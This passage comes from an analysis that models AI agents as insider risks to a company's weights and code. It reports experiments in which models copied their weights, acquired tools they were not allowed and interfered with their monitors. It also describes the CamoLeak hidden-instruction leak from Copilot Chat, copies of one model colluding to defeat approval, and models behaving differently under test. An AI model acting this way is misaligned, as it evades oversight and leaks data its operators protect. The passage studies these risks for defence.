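AI developers and other organisations now give AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) access that only employees once had. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that organisations should treat such models as insider risks. An agent with goals its developers did not intend could misuse its access to leak or steal information. The memorandum concerns US government agencies and contractors, but its argument also applies to a developer whose own models can read its code.

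Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, quietly obtained tools they were not supposed to use, and interfered with the systems that monitored them. They caution that behaviour in artificial tests may not carry over to real use. The experiments, like the RAND ratings, are therefore a reason to add a node but not a source for its probability.

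The memorandum calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The harm from a stolen file may be the same whoever copies it, but the comparison is misleading for calculating probabilities, because copies of one model resemble each other far more than employees do. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and treats each as an employee with an independent 0.001 chance of turning hostile in a year. The chance that at least one turns hostile is then 0.63. If all the agents are copies of one model, and the uncertainty is about whether that model has a harmful tendency, the chance could be 0.001, but all 1,000 would then have the tendency at once. It is better to give each model its own parent node in the graph, with arrows to all of its copies.

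This matters most for approval. If a hostile agent needs a person to approve its export of the weights, and the person wrongly approves with probability 0.10, the route adds 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.3, or 0.00003, to the risk to the weights. If the approver is another copy of the same model and approves whatever the first one asks, the two-person rule works more like a one-person rule, and the route adds 0.0003. The total risk to the weights would then rise from 0.0011 to 0.0014.

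An agent can also leak secrets without being hostile. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe coding assistants that can read all of a company's code and may reveal one team's work to another. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code from private repositories, a flaw they called CamoLeak. In such an attack, the agent is in the position of a deceived employee, so its node should have an outsider as its parent. An assistant that can read all ten compartments could undo much of the benefit of dividing them.

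A company can test an agent far more often than it can test an employee, but the agent's rate of harmful actions remains uncertain. By the rule of three, 3,000 test runs without a harmful action put the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate at 1 in 1,000 runs. At that rate, agents that carry out 100,000 tasks a year could still take about 100 harmful actions. The limit is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, which may not be true of a model that can recognise a test.
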